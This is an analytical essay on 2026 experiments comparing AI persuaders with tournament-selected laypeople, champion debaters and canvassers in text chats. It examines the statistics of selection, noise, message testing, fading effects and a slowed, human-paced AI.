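The tournament took place before the first experiment. Over three weeks, 1,154 crowdworkers, recruited to resemble the UK population, held 9,475 conversations with 2,634 persuadees. In each of four rounds, the researchers estimated how persuasive the remaining entrants were and advanced the top performers. They compared this design to forecasting tournaments, in which a few "superforecasters" consistently outperform everyone else.

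The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to the first experiment, and 87 "selected laypeople" took part. They measured this group again in 993 new conversations, alongside 132 "random laypeople" who had not been through a tournament. They did not reuse the selected group's tournament scores.

| | Random laypeople | Selected laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | 132 | 87 |
| Conversations | 1,108 | 993 |
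| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 |
| Bonus | £10 for the top 10% | About £8 per conversation, plus £250 to £1,000 for the top four |
| Notice | None | 4 days |
| Practice | None | About 13 conversations over 3 hours |
| Persuasive effect (95% interval) | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) |
| AI's lead (95% interval) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |

Using selected instead of random laypeople cut the AI's lead by about a third. The selected group also came within about a point of the debaters, who had years of competitive experience, so selecting the best persuaders from many laypeople can produce a much stronger human comparison group.

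It is less clear why the selected group did better, because besides a good tournament record, its members had twice the hourly pay, larger bonuses, advance notice and practice. They had also stayed in a three-week competition, which probably removed some people who didn't care much about the task. The practice may have helped less than its length suggests, because entrants learned only whether they had advanced. They could get used to the platform and rehearse their arguments, but they couldn't tell which arguments had worked.

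A cleaner test would add two groups. The first would be random laypeople with the same pay, notice and amount of practice as the winners, and comparing them with the winners would isolate the effect of selection. The second would be tournament winners with the original random group's pay and no notice, to show how much the winners' better terms had helped. Without these groups, the size of the selection effect has to be calculated using an estimate of how much people differ.

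### How good is the best of a thousand?

If persuasiveness follows a normal distribution, the best person in a group of *n* has an expected persuasive effect of:

expected best = mean + *c* × spread between persuaders

Here *c* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* typically exceeds the average. It has no simple exact formula, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it, giving 1.54 for *n* = 10 and 2.51 for *n* = 100. For larger groups, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a formula that works for up to 100 million people:

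*c* ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 3.24 for 1,000 people and 4.87 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds less than the one before.

The spread is harder to determine. The pooled estimate was 0.7 pp, but another result from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests a larger spread among the selected laypeople. They calculated that a new persuader drawn from this group would have a 0.09% chance of beating the AI. In a normal distribution, 0.09% of people are more than 3.12 standard deviations above the mean. With the first two experiments combined, the AI's effect was 13.9 pp, which was 6.7 pp above the selected laypeople's average, so their spread must have been about 6.7 / 3.12 ≈ 2.1 pp.

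Starting from the random laypeople's average of 4.7 pp, the two spreads lead to quite different champions:

| People searched | *c* | Expected best, spread of 0.7 pp | Expected best, spread of 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 pp | 7.8 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.5 pp | 9.7 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.0 pp | 11.2 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 8.1 pp | 14.4 pp |

Even if researchers could perfectly identify the best of 1,000 random laypeople, that person would fall short of the AI's 12.9 pp whether the spread was 0.7 pp or 2 pp. The best person in a million would beat the AI if the spread was 2 pp, but would not come close if it was 0.7 pp. Even with the larger spread, a campaign would have great trouble finding that person.

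The best of 1,000 would match the AI if the spread among random laypeople were about 2.5 pp. The published results don't quite rule this out. A random layperson's chance of beating the AI was below 0.09%, which by the same method as before puts the spread at no more than about 2.9 pp. These estimates also assume a normal distribution, which matters most at the extremes. If a few people are exceptionally persuasive, the best of 1,000 could be much better than estimated here.

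### The highest score is mostly luck

A real tournament can't identify the best person perfectly, because one conversation says little about a persuader. The persuadee may have been stubborn, easily swayed or distracted. Averaging more conversations reduces this noise, and reliability measures how much of the variation in the averages reflects real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance / conversations per person)

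True variance is the square of the spread between persuaders. Noise variance is the square of the standard deviation of one persuader's results from conversation to conversation. A standard deviation of 20 pp is roughly consistent with the published margins of error, so the noise variance is about 400. With a spread of 2 pp and 13 conversations each, the reliability is:

4 / (4 + 400/13) ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% of the variation in scores would come from real differences in persuasiveness. The rest would be luck.

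To see what this does to a search, follow the person with the highest score among 1,000 entrants. Noise widens the scores, whose standard deviation is √(4 + 400/13) ≈ 5.9 pp instead of 2. The top score is therefore about 3.24 × 5.9 ≈ 19.1 pp above the mean, or 23.8 pp in total. But only 11.5% of that lead is real, before rounding the reliability, so the winner's true effect is about 4.7 + 0.115 × 19.1 ≈ 6.9 pp. These two steps combine into one formula:

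expected true effect of the winner = mean + *c* × spread × √reliability

The square root appears because noise lowers the share of the winner's lead that is real but also makes that lead larger.

| Conversations per person | Top score, spread of 0.7 pp | Winner's true effect | Top score, spread of 2 pp | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 22.8 pp | 5.0 pp | 23.8 pp | 6.9 pp |
| 100 | 11.6 pp | 5.4 pp | 13.9 pp | 9.3 pp |
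| 1,000 | 7.8 pp | 6.4 pp | 11.5 pp | 10.9 pp |

If each person had 13 conversations, the top scorer would appear nearly twice as persuasive as the AI but would actually be about half as persuasive as it. The top score would also be almost the same whether people differed a little or a lot in persuasiveness, so an impressive winning score isn't evidence that the winner is exceptional.

More testing helps, but it quickly becomes impractical. At 14 minutes per chat, 1,000 conversations would take each entrant about 233 hours. A tournament of 1,000 people would then need a million conversations, compared with 9,475 in the actual tournament.

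Because of the winner's curse, researchers have to retest winners, and on new persuadees, since people who have already discussed the issue may have less room left to change their mind. The curse also inflates the average score of a group of winners. The top 10% of a normal distribution average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if every entrant had held 13 conversations, the raw scores of the top tenth would have averaged about 15 pp. Researchers who compared those scores with the AI's 12.9 pp would have concluded that the humans were more persuasive, but when Hackenburg and colleagues retested their winners, the result was 7.2 pp.

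The retest gives a good estimate of the average for all 87 selected laypeople, because luck largely cancels out over 993 conversations. Its estimate for any one of them is much less reliable, since each held only about 11. A sponsor who wanted to hire the best persuader would need to test the leading candidates in many more conversations.

### How much did selection add?

The same formula can estimate how much of the selected laypeople's 2.5-point improvement came from selection. For the top 10% instead of the single best person, *c* is 1.75. Assuming that every entrant held 13 conversations slightly overstates how well the tournament could identify good persuaders, because the early losers held fewer.

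| Spread among entrants | Expected gain from selecting the top 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.7 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| 2.9 pp | 2.4 pp |

If the spread were 0.7 pp, choosing the top tenth would have achieved almost nothing, and the better pay, notice, practice and persistence would have to explain most of the gain. If the spread were 2 pp, selection would explain about half of the gain. At the upper limit of 2.9 pp, selection could explain nearly all of it.

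The gain has a margin of error of about 1.8 pp on the same assumptions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 pp. That range is compatible with a selection effect of 1.2 pp and no other cause. It is harder to reconcile with a spread of 0.7 pp, unless the selected group's better terms also helped.

The 7.2 pp therefore reflects the performance of people who did well in a short, noisy contest and then had more reason to try and more time to prepare. It is not a good measure of the natural ability of the top tenth of the population. These people are still a useful comparison group for an organisation that would recruit, train and pay its persuaders in a similar way.

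### The best person and the best message

A campaign that plans to send out a leaflet or an advertisement needs the most persuasive message on one issue. Searching for that message is different from searching for the most persuasive person, whom the campaign may not need.

A tournament score averages over many conversations. The person with the highest true average may still have no good argument about the monarchy, and a mediocre persuader may write an excellent one. Suppose that people's averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, and that each person's messages have a standard deviation of 2 pp around their own average. If 1,000 people each write one message, the standard deviation of the messages is √(0.7² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 pp. The best message would then be about 6.9 pp better than average, while the best person would be only 2.3 pp better than average. So the best human message can be much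 better than the average one even when persuaders' averages differ little.

Campaign advertisements do vary substantially in how well they persuade. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed tests of 617 video advertisements by 51 Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. They could not observe any advertisement's true effect, but they estimated how much the true effects varied by calculating how much variation sampling error would produce and attributing the rest to real differences.

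In the 2018 elections, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 pp, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.4 pp. The effects were smaller in 2020, but across the elections the standard deviation was about half the average effect. If the 2018 effects were normally distributed, the best of ten advertisements would move vote choice by about 4.5 pp, twice as much as the average one. The best of ten random laypeople would be 23% better than the average layperson if laypeople's effects had a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, and 66% better if it were 2 pp.

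Messages are also easier to test than people, because a thousand people can watch the same advertisement at once, while a persuader must hold a thousand separate conversations. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per respondent and of producing an advertisement at $15,000. In their simulations of a typical Senate race, campaigns won the most votes when they spent about 10% to 13% of their media budgets on making and testing alternative advertisements. The simulations assume that when advertisements go on air, the differences between them measured in surveys shrink in the same proportion as their average effect.

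Comparing the best human message with an average AI message would favour the humans, just as the Zurich team's 16 drafts favoured the AI. For a fair contest, researchers would collect the same number of messages from each side, test them equally often and retest the two winners on new readers. The result still wouldn't show which side is more persuasive in live conversation, where the persuader has to answer whatever the other person says.

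### Why not ask an expert to choose?

Experienced campaigners don't seem to be good at picking the best message, though asking them would be quicker than testing. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues and asked political practitioners and laypeople to predict them. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than laypeople once the researchers had allowed for laypeople's tendency to expect larger effects.

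General rules about good advertising don't seem to help much either. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features that academics and campaigners consider important, such as tone, emotion, testimonials and new facts, predicted which advertisements worked. The results changed from one election to the next. Only how "pushy" an advertisement was had a consistent and statistically significant association in both sets of 2020 races, and that was with how much people liked the candidates, not with how they intended to vote.

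*Politicizing mask-wearing* does provide some evidence that expertise helps. In that study, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were correlated with the real effects, although every group expected the messages to work better than they did. Expertise may be more useful for health messages than for political ones. But with only seven messages, one or two lucky guesses can change the correlation a lot, so the larger political study is better evidence about choosing campaign messages.

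The earlier formula can also estimate the gain from letting an expert choose. Its √reliability term is the correlation between people's scores and their true effects, so the correlation between an expert's predictions and the true effects can replace it. If that correlation is 0.1, an expert who picks the most promising of ten 2018 advertisements gains about 1.54 × 1.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2 pp over a random choice. If viewers' answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, a test with 500 viewers per advertisement would produce scores with a correlation of about 0.6 with the true effects, and choosing the top scorer would gain about 1.3 pp.

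Professional writers can therefore supply messages for a human comparison group, but their opinion of which one is best is a poor substitute for testing. The same doubt applies to the debaters' vote on the ten policy proposals, in which they picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. If their intuitions were no better than those of political practitioners, the choice may have given them little advantage.

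## Trained and professional persuaders: champion debaters and canvassers

Nature Asia reported that Project Debater, an AI system IBM built to argue aloud for or against a motion, lost to expert human debaters. In 2021, Noam Slonim of IBM said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that across 80 topics the system was still "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters. About five years later, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer AI models against elite debaters and professional canvassers in live text chats, and the AI beat both groups.

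### Fifty-six debaters

The tournament winners were ordinary people who had practiced and been selected, whereas the debaters had trained for years. The researchers recruited 56 debaters for the first experiment, four of whom had won a world championship. The paper's abstract calls the whole group "world championship debaters", and Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) repeated the phrase. It is easy to misread as meaning that all 56 were world champions.

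The researchers gave the debaters every advantage they could think of that the format allowed. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Each also spent around an hour and a half on about five practice conversations with real persuadees. They got used to the chat software and to how Prolific participants respond, but didn't find out whether they had changed anyone's mind.

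The AI still led the debaters by 4.6 pp. Its effect was about 12.9 pp, which implies an effect of roughly 8.3 pp for the debaters and makes the AI about one and a half times as persuasive.

The working conditions don't seem to explain this. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row and might have got tired, but their results did not decline from one conversation to the next. Persuadees also waited longer for a human partner than for an AI, because a human had to become available, but the researchers found that the wait had not affected the AI's lead.

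A more serious doubt is whether debating is the right training. Some of it clearly is, since debaters learn to spot the weak point in an objection and answer it quickly. But they mostly speak rather than write, and they try to convince judges, who are supposed to set their own opinions aside and decide which side argued better. Persuadees in these experiments reported their own opinions, and someone can admire an argument for raising the pension age and still oppose raising it.

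### Coaching by the AI that beat them

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and received a coaching tool. It worked in three ways:

1. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them.
2. They could look through their performance history, which gave them their first feedback on how persuasive they had been.
3. They could see what the AI would have said at key moments.

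The debaters then argued with persuadees again. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 pp. The lead shrank by less than the debaters gained, probably because the AI's effect also rose slightly.

If each group held about 1,000 conversations, as the researchers planned, the margin of error on the gain is around 1.8 pp, so coaching could have added almost 3 pp or nothing. Because the gain comes from a before-and-after comparison, it also includes the effects of experience and of which debaters returned. If the 13 who didn't return were less keen than the rest, their absence could account for some of the gain.

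The improvement may have been so small because the performance history was mostly noise. Splitting 1,000 conversations evenly among 56 debaters gives each about 18 results to learn from. If results vary by 20 pp from one conversation to the next, as I assumed for the tournament, a debater's best result probably came from an easily persuaded partner. A debater who studies that conversation may copy an argument that had no effect and drop one that worked.

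The AI had a much better source of feedback than the debaters because its instructions drew on the earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people. The coaching tool's example replies passed some of this on to the debaters, but knowing what the AI would have said didn't necessarily mean they could type it in time.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans "does not appear to close that gap". This is right for the training they gave, but their result is weaker evidence about what a persuader could learn from, say, a year of scored conversations, which nobody has tried.

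### Nineteen canvassers

Debaters are experts at arguing, but few organisations would hire them to persuade the public. Canvassers do that for a living, approaching strangers, often on the doorstep, to ask for support or money. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

The researchers paid them £140 an hour, told them the issues seven days in advance and let them compete for the same prizes as the tournament winners. They moved persuadees by 6.9 pp (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), and the AI's lead over them was 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5).

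The canvassers' careers seem to have helped surprisingly little. They scored about the same as the tournament winners (7.2 pp), who were crowdworkers paid £24 an hour. The intervals are wide enough that the canvassers could be somewhat better or worse than the winners, but a large advantage looks unlikely.

Several things could explain this. The canvassers were used to raising money face to face, but in the chats they had to type about museum exhibits and benefit caps. They also had a third as much notice as the debaters and no say in which issues they discussed. And 10,000 conversations is a measure of experience, much as 30 deltas was on Reddit. It shows that a canvasser stayed in the job, which presumably requires some success, but not how good they were at it. Canvassing also gives little feedback on opinions, because canvassers see who signs up and who shuts the door but almost never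 learn whose view moved by seven points.

The statistical analysis accounts for differences between individual canvassers, so its margin of error isn't misleadingly narrow, unlike the one for the political consultants' 18 messages. But the canvassers all came from one firm, so we can't tell from the analysis whether another firm's staff would have done better.

### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment was much closer to the canvassers' real job. In it, 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. At least 17 of the 18 must have already used the platform in the earlier canvasser test, because the experiments involved 295 human persuaders in total, only 20 of whom can have been canvassers.

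The researchers used only their most persuasive model, Claude Opus 4.6, and told it to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes, and then the persuadee chose how much to give.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more of the £1 than the control group did, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. In the June version of the paper, these figures were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as "more than 3x" as effective as the canvassers.

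The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio. Both effects are measured against the same control group's average, so an error in that average changes both by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged. If the control group happened to give 5 pence more than it would in a repeat of the experiment, which is within the margin of error reported in June, the true effects would be 26.3 and 11.6 pence, and the AI would be 2.3 times as effective. If it happened to give 5 pence less, they would be 16.3 and 1.6 pence, and the AI would be ten times as effective.

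In the June analysis, the AI was better than the canvassers at getting people to donate and at getting donors to give more. Persuadees also rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. The largest gap was on "implementation intentions", which are concrete plans for when and how to act.

I doubt this shows seven separate skills. People who have just given away money may remember the whole conversation more warmly and rate their partner higher on everything. The ratings still fit poorly with the view that canvassers persuade through warmth, because persuadees found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, at least in text.

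Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objected that the paper substantially overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low and that the results might differ for large or recurring donations. The objection seems right to me. The most anyone could give was £1, from a bonus they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's average donor gave more than 36 times that. Someone asked for that much will probably consider whether they trust the person asking and whether they can afford it, and a canvasser's experience may matter more for such requests.

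The fourth experiment also can't show whether canvassers did worse on donations than on politics. The AI's relative lead was larger on donations, but the researchers had switched from a mix of models to their best one, and from measuring opinions to measuring donations.

### Months later

The September 2026 follow-up survey took place a median of ten months after the chats in the first two experiments, five months after the canvassers' political chats and four and a half months after the donation test. People rated the same policies again, and those from the donation test received another £1 and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

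The effects on opinion had mostly faded by the follow-up, whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and there was no detectable effect on donations. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

If the effects fade, the gap between the AI and the debaters narrows too. If only a fifth of each effect survived, the AI's 4.6 pp lead would shrink to about 0.9 pp, which is smaller than the margin of error on the original result. Experiments of this size can show who was more persuasive on the day, but they would struggle to detect a difference months later.

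Canvassers may produce more lasting changes in attitudes when they work in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably shifted political attitudes through long conversations. Those experiments covered different issues and did not involve AI, so they are a reason to run the test face to face but not evidence of how it would turn out.

How much the fading of the effect matters depends on the persuader's goal. A charity seeking a one-off donation needs only the immediate effect, because it keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest. A political campaign needs the effect to last until people vote. It could hold its conversations in the final week before the election, but its opponents could do the same.

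### Did any individual beat the AI?

Group averages can hide exceptional people, and the human persuaders included four world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 318 individual effects from the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI across the two experiments.

The total of 318 includes 132 random laypeople, 87 tournament winners, 56 debaters and 43 coached debaters. The coached debaters were returning participants and are counted twice, so the total covers 275 different people. It excludes the canvassers, whose experiment came later.

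The estimates are not simple averages of each person's results. The statistical model pulls every estimate towards the average for the person's group, and pulls harder when it has less evidence about that person:

adjusted estimate = group average + reliability × (person's raw average − group average)

Reliability means the same here as it did for the tournament. Take a debater with 18 conversations and a raw average of 20 pp, well above the AI. If debaters' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, the reliability is about 0.15 and the adjusted estimate is:

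8.3 + 0.15 × (20 − 8.3) ≈ 10.1 pp

With the pooled spread of 0.7 pp, the reliability is only about 0.02 and the estimate falls to 8.6 pp.

This adjustment gives the best guess for each person on the evidence available, because most people with a raw average of 20 pp will have been lucky. But it makes "none of 318" sound stronger than it is. A debater could have a true effect of 15 pp, which is better than the AI's, and average exactly 15 pp over 18 conversations. Even with the larger spread, the model would estimate their effect at about 9.3 pp and count them among the people who failed to beat the AI. The highest published estimate, 9.9 pp, is barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7 pp, which is what we'd expect if the model had moved everyone's estimate most of the way towards the average.

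Unadjusted averages have the opposite problem. Suppose that everyone within a group is equally persuasive, that each group held about 1,000 conversations, and that results again vary by 20 pp from one conversation to the next. By luck alone, the raw averages would put some people above the AI's 13.9 pp:

| Group | Conversations each | Group average | Expected number above the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
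| Random laypeople | 8 | 4.7 pp | 13 of 132 |
| Tournament winners | 11 | 7.2 pp | 12 of 87 |
| Elite debaters | 18 | 8.3 pp | 7 of 56 |
| Coached debaters | 23 | 9.7 pp | 7 of 43 |

Nearly 40 of the 318 raw scores would therefore beat the AI's even if no person were truly more persuasive than the AI. It would be misleading to report either that dozens of humans out-persuaded AI or that nobody can. The raw scores would be evidence of people who can only if many more than 40 were above the AI's, or if the same people came out on top again in a second test.

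Giving the few people with the highest raw scores several hundred new conversations each would settle the question. With 400 conversations, a person's average has a standard error of 1 pp, which is small enough to distinguish a true average of 15 pp from one of 9 pp. At 14 minutes per conversation, each person would chat for about 93 hours. At the canvassers' rate, that would cost about £13,000 per person, a large but not absurd amount for a government institute.

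### Was the test fair to the experts?

The most obvious objection is that canvassers usually talk to people rather than type. Face to face, they can use their voice, notice when someone is losing interest and change the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people might be more persuasive in person, or less so, but they cite two recent studies that lead them to expect less benefit from talking in person. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

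These studies weaken the complaint but don't refute it. The first covers recorded messages, which can't react to anyone. The second rules out one explanation of what good canvassers do but leaves others, such as having someone's full attention or being the kind of person they trust. The results cover only text, and the researchers narrowed their claim to reflect this in the November version of the paper. In June they had concluded that AI was a more capable persuader than the most expert humans they could recruit. They now say it was more capable in text-based conversation than the experts they tested.

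The chat software's bans on pasting and on typing while waiting kept AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the bans may also have slowed people down. I think the ban on pasting probably hindered the debaters more, because they had spent eight hours on research and then had to retype it from memory or notes for each persuadee. A compromise would be to have persuaders write their notes on the platform beforehand, under supervision, and let them insert passages from those notes during the chat.

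The persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a lot of persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. The experiments didn't test this. It is less of a problem for the comparison with canvassers, who spend their working lives talking to strangers.

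For canvassers, the bigger omission is getting people to listen in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that a real canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door, while the people being persuaded had signed up and were paid to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt, says people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion at all. The political chats took around 14 minutes of participants' time.

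The 2026 US midterm elections provide a little evidence on this. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign had AI chatbots text voters, 1.7% of those targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is roughly two or three in every thousand voters targeted. This suggests that it is hard to get voters into a 14-minute chat outside an experiment. But the figures include no comparison with human texters, and voters probably ignore political texts from strangers, whether human or AI. The figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that the AI's effects in the experiments would carry over to a campaign, but a much weaker reason to think that a human would be more persuasive there.

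The last objection, which Hackenburg and colleagues raise themselves, is that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians may do better than the experts they tested. Linch distinguishes the median professional at a task from the best people alive, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The canvassers are ordinary professionals. The debaters are near the top of their field, but that field is competitive debating rather than persuasion in general. Linch guesses that AI is currently somewhere between the median person and the median professional, which seems to contradict the experiments. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because Linch counts getting attention, building relationships and deceiving people as part of persuasion. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to experiments.

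### Matching the expert to the task

Neither expert group was an exact fit for a text chat about policy. Debaters know the arguments but are used to persuading judges, while canvassers, who know the public better, are used to talking on doorsteps and asking for money. The debaters scored about 1.4 percentage points higher, but a difference that small could be due to chance, and they also had longer to prepare and had picked the issues.

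| Task | Experts who do it already | Did the 2026 experiments test them at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Win a formal debate before judges | Competitive debaters | No |
| Change a stranger's view of a policy by text | Campaign staff who text voters | No, debaters and canvassers stood in for them |
| Raise a small donation by text | Fundraisers who work by text | Partly, with fundraisers used to working in person |
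| Sign up a regular donor on the doorstep | Canvassers | No |
| Close a large sale or agree a contract | Salespeople and negotiators | No |
| Advise someone over several years | Their own doctor or a friend | No |

This is less serious than the column of noes suggests, because an expert in a neighbouring task should still be better than a random crowdworker, and both groups were. The AI hadn't been built for any of these tasks either. But the claim that "AI out-persuades experts" is about experts working slightly outside their expertise, in a medium that suits the AI.

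The one group I would add is people who sell things over live chat. They type to strangers all day, often in several conversations at once. Unlike the debaters, they have had feedback on thousands of conversations, because each one either ends in a sale or doesn't. Their employers also have years of sales records, which researchers could use to recruit the best sellers instead of running a tournament.

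## Equal length, speed and effort: slowing the AI to human pace

Text chat suits AI partly because AI writes quickly. In the 2026 chats, uncoached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI sent 294 almost instantly. At that pace, the debaters would need more than eight minutes to match the length of the AI's reply, and few strangers would wait that long. The AI's lead could therefore come from better arguments or from fitting more of them into the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by making the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

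### Fifty-one words after ninety-two seconds

The second experiment included the slowed AI alongside the usual AI and the coached debaters. The software delayed each of the slowed AI's replies by a randomly chosen time, with a target of 92 seconds.

Length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

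next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned sample collected so far, and M is the model's average length up to that point. The formula gives the average that the remaining messages need for the final average to equal E. Suppose that the goal is 51 words, 40% of the sample is in, and the model has averaged 60 words:

(51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 27 / 0.6 = 45

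If the model averages 45 words from then on, it will finish at 51.

This matches average length but not the length of each message. If the model were still averaging 60 words with 80% of the sample collected, its target for the rest would be 15 words, which is barely enough for an argument. A human debater could answer a simple question in 20 words and a hard one in 90.

The "human pace" also depended partly on the chat software's bans on pasting and on typing while waiting, because the debaters' 95 seconds included work that a campaigner might normally do in advance. Looser rules would have made the debaters faster but also loosened the AI's limits, so it isn't clear which side the rules favoured in this comparison.

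### A tie with coached debaters

The limits on the AI removed its whole lead over the coached debaters. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5), almost exactly its lead over the coached debaters.

They had not made the two sides equal in every respect, however. After coaching, the debaters wrote about 19% more words per message than before, so their messages were longer than the slowed AI's. Their conversations also had fewer exchanges. Multiplying the published averages gives rough totals:

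| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 51 (target) | About 61 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Persuader's words per conversation | About 1,900 | About 330 | About 290 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Checkable claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The slowed AI wrote slightly more in total because persuadees stayed longer, and keeping them in the conversation may itself be a persuasive skill. The AI also made more claims per word when it had to write less, so cutting its words by more than 80% cut its claims by only about two thirds.

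Uncoached debaters would be a closer match in length, since the researchers took the AI's limits from them. But they took part in the first experiment and the slowed AI in the second, so this comparison is less reliable. The slowed AI leads by 1.0 to 1.8 pp, depending on which published estimates are used. The margin of error is at least 1.5 pp, so the AI may have had a small lead or none.

The same kind of comparison suggests that the slowed AI would still have been more persuasive than the other human groups. If its effect was about 9.7 pp, like the coached debaters', it was roughly 5 pp ahead of random crowdworkers and 2.5 pp ahead of the tournament winners. An AI at human pace therefore ties with elite debaters after coaching, but probably not with ordinary people.

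### Do extra facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI won mainly by supplying more information. They used an automated system to find all the checkable claims in the chats, true or false. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). On this scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion.

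Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI took about 12 points off both its rating for strong arguments and its rating for how much people had learned. Its ratings for being enjoyable and for making people feel understood fell by only about half as much, and people rated it 7.5 points more human.

Still, the experiment doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the claims. The researchers shortened the AI's messages and delayed them at the same time, which also reduced the number of claims. The 4.2 pp loss is the combined effect of these changes. Perhaps people lost interest while they waited. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones separately would show how much each limit mattered.

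An R² of 0.89 is also less impressive when it comes from a handful of group averages. The human groups alone gave the same figure, but there were only four of them, and an R² of 0.89 from four points just misses statistical significance. Those groups also differed in pay, preparation and skill, any of which could raise both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. And a receptive persuadee may chat for longer, giving the persuader time to make more claims.

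The slowed AI fits the theory poorly, because it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people were 1.4 pp more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0) with the slowed AI included and 0.9 pp less persuasive (−3.0 to 1.1) without it. Neither difference is significant, but the change suggests that the slowed AI's claims were individually less persuasive, perhaps because a 51-word message containing several facts has little room to explain why any of them matters.

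This is consistent with earlier results. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, going from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 pp, nearly twice the actual drop. That gap supports the later use of a logarithmic scale, since the thirtieth claim probably adds less than the third.

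*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* provides evidence against the theory. A model rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for how heavily the chatbot relied on sources, evidence and numbers, and these ratings had no detectable association with attitude change. But such a rating is cruder than a count, and a chatbot may cite more evidence when someone is resisting, which would hide any benefit.

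Another possibility is that long, instant messages overwhelm people, leaving them little chance to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner. But in the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. This counts against the idea, though the effects were so small by then that the comparison is imprecise.

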